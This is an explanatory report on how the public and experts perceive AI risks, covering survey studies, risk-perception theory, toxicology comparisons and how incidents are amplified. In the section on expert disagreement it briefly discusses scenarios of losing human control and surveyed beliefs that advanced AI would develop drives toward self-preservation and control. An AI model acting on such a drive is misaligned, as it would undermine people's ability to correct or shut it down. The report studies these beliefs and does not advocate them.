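| Fraud and deepfakes | Medium | Medium | Involuntary but rarely fatal; an old crime with new tools |
| Biased decisions | Medium | High | Unfair by definition; the person affected usually cannot see it happen |
| Job loss | Medium | Medium | Involuntary and unevenly spread; unemployment is familiar, but its future extent is not |
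| Accidents in critical infrastructure | High | Medium | Many deaths at once; blackouts are familiar, but AI as their cause is not |
| Loss of human control | High | High | Uncontrollable by definition, without precedent, and disputed among scientists |

Every placement in the table is inferred rather than taken from people's ratings. Researchers have directly measured how risky people consider particular uses and effects of AI, but those ratings match the table less closely than one might hope.

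### Easy examples and general feelings

Few people have the time or information to work through a list of qualities for each new technology, so they use shortcuts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called one of these *availability*, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when an example is memorable for some other reason. Almost anyone can picture a machine turning on its makers, because films have shown it for decades. An unfair refusal by a loan algorithm is harder to picture, because the applicant receives only a letter and may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

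Availability may explain less of the fear of AI than it seems to. Sjöberg (2000) concluded in *Factors in Risk Perception* that biases of this kind account for only a small part of perceived risk, and that research had not clearly shown the media to be a cause either. Availability also concerns how likely an event seems, which is separate from its signal value, or how much it seems to reveal about future danger.

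The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging both the risks and the benefits of something by whether it feels good or bad overall. People who enjoy using a chatbot will tend to call it useful and safe, and people who find it creepy will tend to disagree on both counts. As this would predict, higher ratings of benefit go with lower ratings of risk across many technologies. But a large benefit doesn't imply a small risk. Surgery is both dangerous and very useful, and a powerful AI system could be too.

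Melissa Finucane and colleagues ran an experiment, which gives better evidence than a correlation. They told people only about the risks of a technology or only about its benefits, then asked them to judge both. People who heard that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found that judgments of risk and benefit moved in opposite directions.

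The habit isn't always a mistake. Someone who distrusts an AI company might reasonably expect its product to be less useful and less safe than advertised. Their survey answers would then show the same pattern without any heuristic.

### Seventy-one futures

Brauner and colleagues applied this approach to AI in the study whose scenarios ranged from new jobs to machines that see humans as a threat. The figures here come from an August 2025 manuscript; a journal version appeared in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The researchers surveyed 1,100 people in Germany through a commercial panel and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. "Expert" was a fairly generous label, since 11 of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as basic and half had worked in the field for five years or less.

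Each participant saw 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years and rated each one on six-point scales. The researchers converted the answers to a range from −100% to +100%, with zero as the midpoint. A risk score of 34.7% therefore means the average answer was about a third of the way from neutral to the highest possible risk, not that 34.7% of people saw a risk or that anyone put the chance of harm at 34.7%.

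| Average rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likelihood within ten years | 12.7% | 25.2% |
| Risk to oneself | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| Benefit | −5.2% | 15.3% |
| Overall value | −19.7% | −4.0% |

One step on the original scale equals 40 percentage points, so the groups differed by about four-tenths of a step on risk and on value, and by half a step on benefit. Brauner and colleagues describe the effects as generally small. Even the experts' average for value was slightly negative, but that average is weak evidence about AI in general because it depends on how many unpleasant scenarios the researchers included.

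The averages also hide exceptions like those in the Pew surveys. The public saw much more risk than experts in AI that flies airplanes by itself (37.0% against −13.0%) or decides on medical treatment (45.9% against 12.8%). The experts saw more risk in AI that favours certain groups of people (62.3% against 38.2%), writes news independently (70.2% against 50.3%) or supervises people's behaviour in public (61.5% against 45.8%). The public seems to have reacted more to machines taking over a skilled person's job, and the experts to what AI does to information, fairness and privacy. One counterexample is AI that decides whom to hire and fire, which both groups rated as nearly equally risky.

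The public gave the scenario in which AI destroys humanity a risk rating of 42.3%, lower than AI destroying many jobs (48.7%) and well below misuse by criminals (68.4%), the highest of all. Dread alone would not have predicted these ratings. The wording of the question may partly explain them, because it asked about risk "for yourself personally", and people may have given a lower rating to a catastrophe they didn't expect to see. But across the 71 scenarios, the public's ratings of likelihood and risk were barely correlated (0.15). Perhaps extinction is too abstract to frighten people as much as theft does.

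### Which futures seem likely

Experts rated most scenarios as more likely than the public did, but they rated the most frightening ones as less likely. The public rated the likelihood of humanity's destruction at −19.8%, while experts rated it at −76.0%. For AI that humans can no longer control, the public's rating was 18.1% and the experts' was −24.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute found the reverse for a much smaller disaster.

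Some of this difference could come from uncertainty. A person with no idea whether something will happen is likely to choose an answer near the middle of the scale, and the public's averages were much closer to the middle than the experts' were. The public gave higher ratings than the experts to things the experts thought very unlikely, but lower ratings to things the experts thought nearly certain, such as criminal misuse (67.7% against 90.5%). One of the largest differences was over AI that favours certain groups, which the experts rated at 66.7% and the public at 13.0%. On extinction, the public still leaned towards "will not happen", but less firmly than the experts did.

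Uncertainty cannot explain the result on lost control, where the two groups' ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. Availability could explain it, since stories about AI often involve a machine that nobody can stop, but Brauner and colleagues did not ask what participants had in mind. The difference also does not prove the public wrong. Some of the experts' opinions may also be out of date, because AI systems improved so fast after the survey.

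### One feeling or two judgments

The public and experts differed most in how strongly seeing more risk went with seeing less benefit. Brauner and colleagues averaged each participant's answers and found a correlation between perceived risk and benefit of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. A correlation of −1 would mean that perceived benefit always falls in exact proportion as perceived risk rises, and zero would mean no straight-line relation.

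One would expect this if laypeople relied more on a general feeling about AI, while experts more often thought a system could be both useful and dangerous. But the difference disappears when the same data are averaged by scenario instead of by person, with correlations of −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for experts. Both groups tended to see the riskier scenarios as less useful. The public differs from experts in that a layperson who sees more risk in AI than other laypeople do is also quite likely to see less benefit in it.

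Brauner and colleagues suggest that people may make the two judgments agree to avoid the discomfort of mixed feelings. They also acknowledge that quick ratings of one-line scenarios capture gut reactions better than considered opinions. This presumably applies to the experts too, who spent about ten minutes on the whole survey.

### Do experts weigh risk differently?

The public could rate AI as less valuable for either of two reasons. It might see more risk and less benefit than experts do, or it might see the same things and care more about the risk. Brauner and colleagues report both. They used regression, a method that finds the formula that best predicts one rating from others, and obtained these equations for a person's overall valuation of AI:

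- Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
- Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

An increase in judged risk lowers the public's valuation nearly twice as much as the experts'. This seems like an important difference in priorities, and Brauner and colleagues treat it as a second kind of disagreement, separate from the ratings.

One way to check its importance is to put each group's ratings through the other group's equation. The public's averages were 0.347 for risk and −0.052 for benefit. In the experts' equation, they give −0.101 − (0.195 × 0.347) + (0.623 × −0.052), which comes to −0.201, or about −20%. The four possible combinations are:

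| | With the public's ratings | With the experts' ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public's equation | −19.8% | 0.2% |
| Experts' equation | −20.1% | −4.3% |

This calculation was made for this report and does not appear in the study. It suggests that the gap in value comes mainly from different ratings of risk and benefit. Applying the experts' equation to the public's own ratings would hardly change the public's valuation of AI. The experts put less weight on risk, but their equation also has a lower constant (−0.101 against −0.036), and for ratings like the public's the two differences almost cancel out.

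The same equations show that the gap in value between the public and experts in this study came mostly from the public expecting less benefit from AI, rather than from its fears. Replacing the public's ratings with the experts' raises value by 20.0 points in the public's equation, and 14.4 of those points come from benefit. In the experts' equation, benefit accounts for 12.8 of 15.8 points.

This arithmetic can't show what causes what. If people start with a general feeling about AI and derive their ratings from it, as the affect heuristic implies, then a low opinion of AI would produce the low benefit rating, which is the reverse of what the equations assume. "Useful" and "positive" are also similar questions, so one would be expected to predict the other. The finding that the difference in weights matters little is safer than any claim about why the ratings differ. The analysis by scenario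 supports it, since the weight on risk was nearly the same in both groups (−0.504 for the public and −0.483 for experts).

Weights may differ more between countries. In Brauner, Glawe and colleagues' *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), 60 participants from China gave risk and benefit about equal weight (−0.463 and 0.484), while 52 from Germany gave benefit about twice the weight of risk (−0.337 and 0.715). These were small convenience samples, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a German result holds everywhere.

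### How much the two factors explain

The most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm is the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, whose objection is that its impressive results depend on averaging. Suppose three people rate the risk of three hazards, and all three agree about how dreaded each hazard is:

| Hazard | Dread | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
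| First | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Dread predicts the average risk perfectly, since each extra point of dread adds one point of risk. But most of the variation in the table is between people: C gives every hazard four points more than A does. Dread explains only 20% of the variance in the nine individual ratings. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

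Sjöberg found roughly the same in real data, where the psychometric paradigm explained about 20% of the variance. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calls the paradigm's apparent explanatory power a "statistical illusion". The figure is perhaps 15% for how far people tolerate a risk or want it reduced, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*. Sjöberg also did not accept that many successful replications settle the matter. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that nearly all of them used the same misleading method, so they could be expected to reproduce the same misleading result.

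Sjöberg found that the model improved considerably when it included another factor, the feeling that a risk is unnatural. AI seems likely to evoke this feeling, since many people object to a machine doing what they think only a person should do, but this is a guess.

Defenders of the paradigm can partly answer this criticism. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) examined how individuals judged hazards and found that factors of this kind explained more about their judgments than critics had supposed. Averages are also the right thing to study for some purposes. A government that wants to know which uses of AI will meet public resistance needs to know how a typical person judges different hazards, and the paradigm is good at showing that. It is much less useful for explaining why one person fears AI and another doesn't.

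The studies of AI have the same weakness. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, report that risk and benefit explain 96.4% of the variance in the public's valuation of AI. They calculated that figure by comparing the averages of 71 scenarios. When they compared people instead, it fell to 82%, and even then they averaged each person's answers over 15 scenarios, which smooths out much of the inconsistency in individual answers.

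### Whether experts are different at all

A more basic objection is that experts and laypeople may not judge risk differently. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies available and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and laypeople also differed in traits other than expertise, such as age, sex and education, which earlier research had linked to judgments of risk.

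In a study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, 93% of the experts were male and 88% were highly educated. Among the laypeople, 63% were male and 41% were highly educated. A difference in how the two groups judged the risk might come from the experts' knowledge of computers, but it might also come from gender or education.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier study that had tested how accurately experts and lay people judge risk, and it had 15 experts. They tested insurance underwriters and university students, and both groups were quite good at ranking causes of death by likelihood. The underwriters did only modestly better, and the two groups had similar biases.

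The best reply came from a study of helicopter pilots. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, although the trainees were about eleven years younger on average. Both groups rated the risk of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees rated five of them significantly higher, including electrical failure (49.8 against 29.6) and lightning strikes (68.9 against 48.5), and the experienced pilots' ratings were closer to how often the incidents happened. So expertise can improve risk judgments, even among people with similar backgrounds. However, the two groups did not differ significantly on the other eight incidents, and trainee pilots know far more about flying than a typical member of the public knows about AI.

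Rowe and Wright's criticism still applies to research on AI. About 78% of the experts Brauner and colleagues surveyed were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51. Brauner and colleagues repeated their analysis with equal numbers of experts and laypeople, but equal numbers don't correct for the differences in gender and age. Among Pew's experts, men were more optimistic than women, so a matched comparison would probably show a smaller gap between experts and the public.

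The pilots also had feedback that AI researchers mostly lack. After every accident, a committee investigates and sends a report on the causes to all units, so pilots can keep correcting their sense of what is dangerous. AI researchers get similar feedback on inaccurate answers and biased decisions, but they have no accident reports on the loss of human control, so there is much less reason to expect experience to have made their judgment of that risk accurate.

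## Why experts judge differently, and from one another

Where experts and the public judge AI differently, expertise may not be the reason. People who work on AI know more about it, but they also use it more, may hold different values, and were probably not afraid of it when they chose their careers. Many also earn their living from it. These influences are hard to separate in surveys because they tend to occur in the same people. Some of the best evidence comes from toxicology, where researchers have compared experts with the public, and with one another, since the late 1980s.

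### What experts know

Knowledge plainly explains part of the gap in toxicology. A basic principle of the field is that the dose makes the poison, so a substance that is deadly in a large amount may be harmless in a tiny one. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Many residents thought of chemicals as simply safe or dangerous. Fewer than half recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer. When researchers later put a similar statement to Canadian toxicologists, more than 80% gave the right answer.

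Something similar may be true of AI. In 2024, 79% of the experts Pew surveyed thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of US adults said they did. The experts are probably closer to the truth, since people often don't notice the AI in social media feeds and fraud checks. People who don't know that a system uses AI can't take its benefits or faults into account.

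But knowledge doesn't make experts agree when the evidence is ambiguous. The Canadian toxicologists also read a summary of four animal studies of one chemical, and only eight of the 150 reached the same four conclusions as the official panel. Experts also judge questions outside their field. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could be conscious, notes that technical AI researchers may lack the theoretical frameworks that specialists in consciousness have. AI researchers are also outside their field when they forecast job losses.

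### What experts gain

Experts also get more out of AI. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence in daily life* that 98% of the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of US adults. Among these users, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public had found chatbots extremely or very helpful, which works out to about 60% of all experts and 11% of all adults. Most experts, unlike most other adults, could therefore think of a good experience of their own with a chatbot when Pew asked about AI's effects.

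If use alone made people optimistic, optimism should have grown as chatbots spread. It has not. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% of US adults were using chatbots by February 2026, but only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. In 2024, 17% had expected a positive effect on the country. (Pew changed the wording of both questions slightly in between.)

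Among both adults under 30 and people with upper incomes, 66% use chatbots, but the two groups have different expectations of AI. Among the young adults, 14% expected AI to be good for society and 48% expected it to be bad, compared with 23% and 33% of people with upper incomes. Familiarity with chatbots cannot explain this difference. Perhaps it depends on how much a person stands to gain or lose, and somebody starting a career has more to lose than somebody who has already had a successful one. Pew did not test this explanation.

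### What experts value

Some questions about AI require almost no technical knowledge, so when experts and the public disagree on them, the cause is probably something else. In 2025, Loakman and Lin asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train AI on public material without the copyright holders' consent (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026). Among practitioners, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the public.

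This looks like a difference in values, but it could also be self-interest. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may do research faster and earn more if they don't have to ask permission. Most people in both groups were still opposed (64% of practitioners and 90% of the public). The researchers recruited through university email lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

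Nanotechnology shows a similar pattern. Brauner and colleagues cite a comparison of 375 laypeople with 46 experts, in which the differences reflected value judgments as well as knowledge. In their own survey, however, the lower weight experts gave to risk hardly affected the overall verdict on AI. Values may matter more when people decide what companies should be allowed to do than when they say whether AI is good or bad overall.

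### Who chooses to work on AI

People who fear a technology are unlikely to spend years learning to build it. This alone would make AI experts less worried than the public, even if working on AI never changed anyone's mind. Surveying students before they choose a field and again ten years later would test this, but the surveys discussed here covered each person at only one point in their career.

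The large number of men among AI experts explains little of the gap in optimism between experts and the public. In Pew's 2024 survey of the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Men seem to have made up roughly three-quarters of the experts, but giving the public the same mix of men and women would raise its positive share only from 17% to about 19%. Women among the experts were also more optimistic than men in the general public, by 36% to 22%. Selection by attitude could explain much more of the gap, but these surveys can't be used to estimate its effect in a comparable way.

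### Where experts work

Toxicologists rely heavily on animal tests to predict what a chemical will do to people. Kraus and colleagues asked them whether a chemical shown to cause cancer in animals is reasonably certain to cause it in humans. Only 22% of those in industry agreed, compared with about half of those in universities and government. The researchers later repeated the question in Canada (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Intuitive Toxicology II*) and Britain (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

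| Toxicologists who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree in all three countries, although the gap between them and university toxicologists was smaller in Britain (10 points) than in the United States (27 points).

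Industry toxicologists were not unusually sceptical of animal tests in general. Asked simply whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, 68% of industry toxicologists in Canada agreed, about as many as elsewhere. In Britain they were more confident than academics (51.7% against 36.9%). Their confidence fell sharply only when the test had found cancer, the result that would hurt a chemical company. Neil (Kraus's later name), Malmfors and Slovic call this an "affiliation bias" in a shorter version of *Intuitive Toxicology*.

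There is also an explanation that doesn't involve self-interest. Animals in cancer studies often receive very large doses, and 86% of the British toxicologists thought such studies overestimate the danger to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. Toxicologists in the British government, who had no products to sell, also lost confidence when the question mentioned cancer (from 50% to 35%).

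The industry toxicologists also differed from the others in more than who paid them. They did more product testing and less research, and in Britain 23% of them were women, compared with 38% in universities. Women in the profession tended to rate risks higher. Values may also partly explain the link between job and judgment. Lynn (1986) examined responses to a proposal from the US workplace safety regulator and found that scientists' choice of assumptions seemed to follow their political and social values, which seemed to vary with where they worked. A company might change its scientists' opinions, or it might attract scientists who already agreed with it.

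The nearest equivalent for AI is a survey question about trust. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so the university experts were not just more distrustful in general. The gap is consistent with employers shaping judgment, but company experts may also know more about the precautions their colleagues take. Pew's private-company category includes businesses that only use AI, so the result is weak evidence about people who work at AI developers.

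The toxicology studies give good reason to ask where an AI expert works, but they don't reliably show how much to adjust for it. Even when toxicologists were asked the same question, the gap between those with different employers varied widely from country to country. Employers probably have more influence where the evidence leaves room for interpretation. If so, their influence on AI experts should be weaker for error rates than for catastrophes, which nobody has been able to observe.

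### Men and women in the same profession

Men and women differ more among Pew's experts than among the public. Male experts expected AI to have better effects on the country than female experts did, and were more likely to be more excited than concerned about it (53% against 30%) and to expect it to benefit them personally (81% against 64%). Female experts were more likely to want greater control over how AI is used in their lives (67% against 54%).

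Pew's survey doesn't explain this, but another of its results may be relevant. Three-quarters of the experts thought that people who design AI take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% thought the same about women's. People who expect a product to suit others better than it suits them have reason to expect less from it.

The cause may not be specific to AI. Among British toxicologists, women were more likely than men to rate the risk as moderate or high for 27 of 29 hazards, from nuclear waste to sunbathing. Training in the same science does not remove every difference between people, although the women and men may have specialised in different parts of it.

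### Two ideas of what AI is

Experts disagree most about catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe), asked 111 of them about the beliefs behind their views. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS. The others included PhD students, some of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also belonged to.

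The experts' answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first thought of AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the second thought of advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. An expert from each cluster could agree about everything AI does today and still disagree about the future.

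The groups are less opposed than this suggests. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. That is reasonable if they think the risks are real but smaller than people generally claim.

Field also asked how well people knew some basic concepts from safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any goal. Another was *scalable oversight*, or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

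| Concept | Never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---:|
| The AI alignment problem (getting AI to reliably pursue human values) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |

Experts who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it.

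Some experts may think catastrophic risks are overstated because they don't know the safety arguments, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, which may explain part of the correlation. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, but 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation, so many had apparently met the idea, or thought of it themselves, without learning the term.

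Field tested whether arguments change minds by giving each person one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and even very different readings had similar effects.

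This does not prove that experts are stubborn. Each reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text. An experiment this small would miss anything but a large effect.

The comparisons between professions are even less certain. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But all nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. Industry experts were the least likely to think that safety work wastes time, so they were not more relaxed on every question.

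### What insiders and outsiders can see

Most surveys of AI experts reveal little about those with the most non-public information. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* recommends separate studies of researchers who develop frontier systems (the most capable ones), because a general sample of AI researchers does not represent them.

These insiders may have worked with a model for months before its release. They may know how it behaved in tests that the company never published, which safeguards failed, and whether a deadline cut the testing short. A professor who has read every published paper could still know none of this. If an insider and a professor disagree about a particular model, the insider may have better evidence. But the insider may also have come to see the model's faults as normal after months of daily work with it.

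Laboratory tests reveal less about what happens once millions of people use a system. According to Gottfried and colleagues, one in five US adults under 30 has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Their families, teachers and doctors may notice harms or benefits that the developer did not test for. Employers can miss things too. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 43% of members of the public who used AI at work did so without their employer's endorsement.

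Outsiders may also be better placed to notice harms that fall on a particular community. Pew received too few replies from Black and Hispanic experts to report their views separately, so its figures for "experts" can't show what those groups would notice first. Outsiders may also be better placed to notice the harms of concentrated power. An engineer at a large AI company may know that the people in charge mean well, while the owner of a small business that depends on the company's product knows how little choice they have when the price or terms change. Both could be right, because they are judging different things.

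### Does knowing more reduce concern?

According to the *knowledge-deficit model*, public concern comes from ignorance, so people will worry less as they learn more. Brauner and colleagues describe two studies that seem to support this. In one, computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did and saw less risk. In the other, people with greater technological competence and familiarity with AI trusted it more.

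They also describe a study with the opposite result, in which Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. These results can all be true, because trusting a system is different from thinking it harmless. A programmer may trust AI to write good code and worry about losing work for that reason.

Pew's 2026 survey shows how views of AI's effect on society vary with how much people have heard about it:

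| Expected effect on society | Heard a lot about AI | Heard a little | Heard nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly good | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| Good and bad in equal measure | 32% | 31% | 14% |
| Mostly bad | 39% | 41% | 25% |
| Unsure | 8% | 16% | 50% |

People who had heard a lot about AI were somewhat more positive than people who had heard a little, but almost equally negative. The clearest difference was in the share who were unsure. Those who had heard nothing were the least negative, although there were only 127 of them. This is a crude measure of knowledge, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that ignorance causes most of the concern.

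Knowledge can also increase disagreement. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2012 that Americans with more scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were not more worried about climate change overall. More knowledge went with slightly more concern among people who favoured equality and collective action, and with less concern among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. In an earlier experiment by Kahan and colleagues on nanotechnology, which few participants knew much about, people with opposing values disagreed more after reading the same balanced information.

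Kahan uses the term *cultural cognition* for people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends. People who are good at reasoning may then use their skill to defend what their group believes.

Scientific training does not seem to prevent this entirely. Among Canadian toxicologists, women and those who thought nuclear power was a high risk to society were more likely to see strong evidence of cancer in animal data on an unrelated chemical. Together with two other factors, these explained only about 16% of the variation in that judgment.

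AI has not yet divided Americans the way climate change has. In February 2026, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected it to have a negative effect on society. But 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans now lack confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, while two years earlier the parties did not differ meaningfully. Pew did not report whether the best-informed members of each party were the furthest apart. If AI becomes a partisan issue, Kahan's results suggest that explaining the technology better could widen the disagreement.

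### What expert judgment is good for

Knowledge and personal benefit probably contribute to the gap, and values clearly matter for some questions. The influence of employers is plausible but hard to measure, and the effect of selection could be large or small. All five make expert judgment more reliable on some questions than on others, so general advice to trust the experts, or not to, isn't much use.

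Expert judgment is hardest to rely on when the risk is catastrophic. Many machine-learning experts know little about the safety literature, safety specialists are a self-selected group, and neither group has past AI catastrophes to learn from. The number of experts on each side is therefore weak evidence about who is right, though their arguments and laboratory evidence still deserve attention.

| Question | How far to rely on AI experts | Reason |
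|---|---|---|
| How often does an existing system make mistakes or biased decisions? | A great deal | They can test it and learn from the results |
| What can an unreleased system do? | On insiders, if outsiders can check their evidence | Few others have seen it, and insiders usually have a stake in it |
| Which tasks will AI be able to do? | Quite far, for the near future | They understand the technology, but progress often surprises them |
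| How many jobs will disappear? | Only in part | Employers, customers and laws also affect the result |
| Could people lose control of AI? | For arguments and evidence more than for a single probability | There are no past cases, and experts start from different ideas of what AI is |
| Can companies be trusted to manage the risk? | Only with knowledge of where the expert works | University and company experts differ by 21 points |
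| How does AI affect the people who use it? | Together with users, families, teachers and doctors | Much of the evidence appears only after release |
| Is a risk acceptable, or a use of AI fair? | No more than on anyone else | The answer depends on values as well as facts |

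## How an incident gains or loses force as it spreads

Most people, including experts, learn about AI failures from someone else. A journalist, a colleague or a stranger online decides what to mention, and whoever hears it decides whether to pass it on. Along the way, a minor failure can become national news, and a serious one can be forgotten.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern and large economic losses. They took the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it can mean either strengthening a signal or weakening it (usually called attenuation).

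### From the event to the response

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant tells a customer to take ten times the right dose of a medicine, and a pharmacist notices in time. The event produces *signals*, pieces of information that people can take as evidence of danger. Here they include the customer's screenshot, the pharmacist's note to head office and the company's apology.

The signals then reach what Kasperson and colleagues call *amplification stations*, the people and institutions that receive information and pass on an altered version of it. Their list includes scientists, regulators, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. These stations could describe the same incident differently and all be telling the truth. A reporter might put the dose in the headline and the pharmacist in the last paragraph, a campaigner might describe the mistake as the latest of many, and a computer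 scientist might say that such mistakes are rare.

Kasperson and colleagues expected an incident's force to depend on how much information circulates about it, how disputed and dramatic that information is, and what associations its words carry. A large volume of coverage may raise concern even if it is balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. Public arguments between experts can also raise concern, by making people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. AI researchers who debate extinction on television may have this effect regardless of who is right.

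People who hear the news then interpret it in light of their values, discuss it with friends, and decide whether to ignore it, avoid the product or demand action. Anyone who repeats the story becomes an amplification station too.

The effects can then spread to firms and technologies that had nothing to do with the event. Other pharmacies might switch off their assistants, insurers might raise their prices, and hospital patients might refuse AI diagnoses. In a real case from the 1980s, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25%.

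The selection of which risks get attention can begin well before a journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical for fumigating soil and grain. Americans were worried about their food and groundwater, so the agency focused on those, although it knew people were also inhaling the chemical from leaded petrol. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard from the start about tainted food and water, but not about the air.

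### Three Mile Island and signal value

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet few accidents in American history had done as much damage to society. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, more public opposition to nuclear power and less use of reactors around the world.

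They attribute this to the accident's high *signal value*, meaning that it seemed to reveal a lot about future danger. A train crash can kill many people without changing anyone's opinion of trains, because people already know roughly how often trains crash and why. But a small reactor accident may suggest that the operators don't understand or control their technology, and that a worse accident could follow.

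Reacting strongly to a harmless accident can be logical. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a new AI system for running water-treatment plants has a sound design. A sound design would have a serious malfunction in 0.1% of years, and an unsound one in 5%. The system has a serious malfunction in its first year, but nobody is hurt. Out of 10,000 systems like it, 9,000 would be sound and have 9 serious malfunctions in a year, while 1,000 would be unsound and have 50. The malfunction therefore raises the chance that the design is unsound from 10% to 50 in 59, or about 85%.

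What people conclude from an incident depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Engineers who were 99.9% sure of the design would see only about a 5% chance that it was unsound after the malfunction. For most AI systems nobody knows these starting probabilities, so two sensible people can draw very different lessons from the same event. An insider who had already seen the fault in testing would learn nothing from the malfunction, while the public might learn a good deal. The insider could then look complacent and the public hysterical, even though neither has made a mistake.

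A strong reaction can also increase the danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues describe shutdown and restart as by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor. In the invented pharmacy, switching off the assistant might remove a tool that had been catching dangerous drug combinations.

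### Harm that few people hear about

Collisions with deer are a clear case of attenuation. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) reports that American drivers hit deer about 500,000 times in 1996, and that 100 people died. The news media rarely mentioned these deaths but reported heavily on industrial waste dumps.

Signal value helps to explain why these collisions draw little attention. Each one is a separate, familiar event with no company to blame, and it reveals nothing new about the next one. The harm looks serious only when somebody adds up the deaths, and a yearly total is less memorable than a disaster. Some AI harms probably follow the same pattern, such as when a screening tool wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants one at a time.

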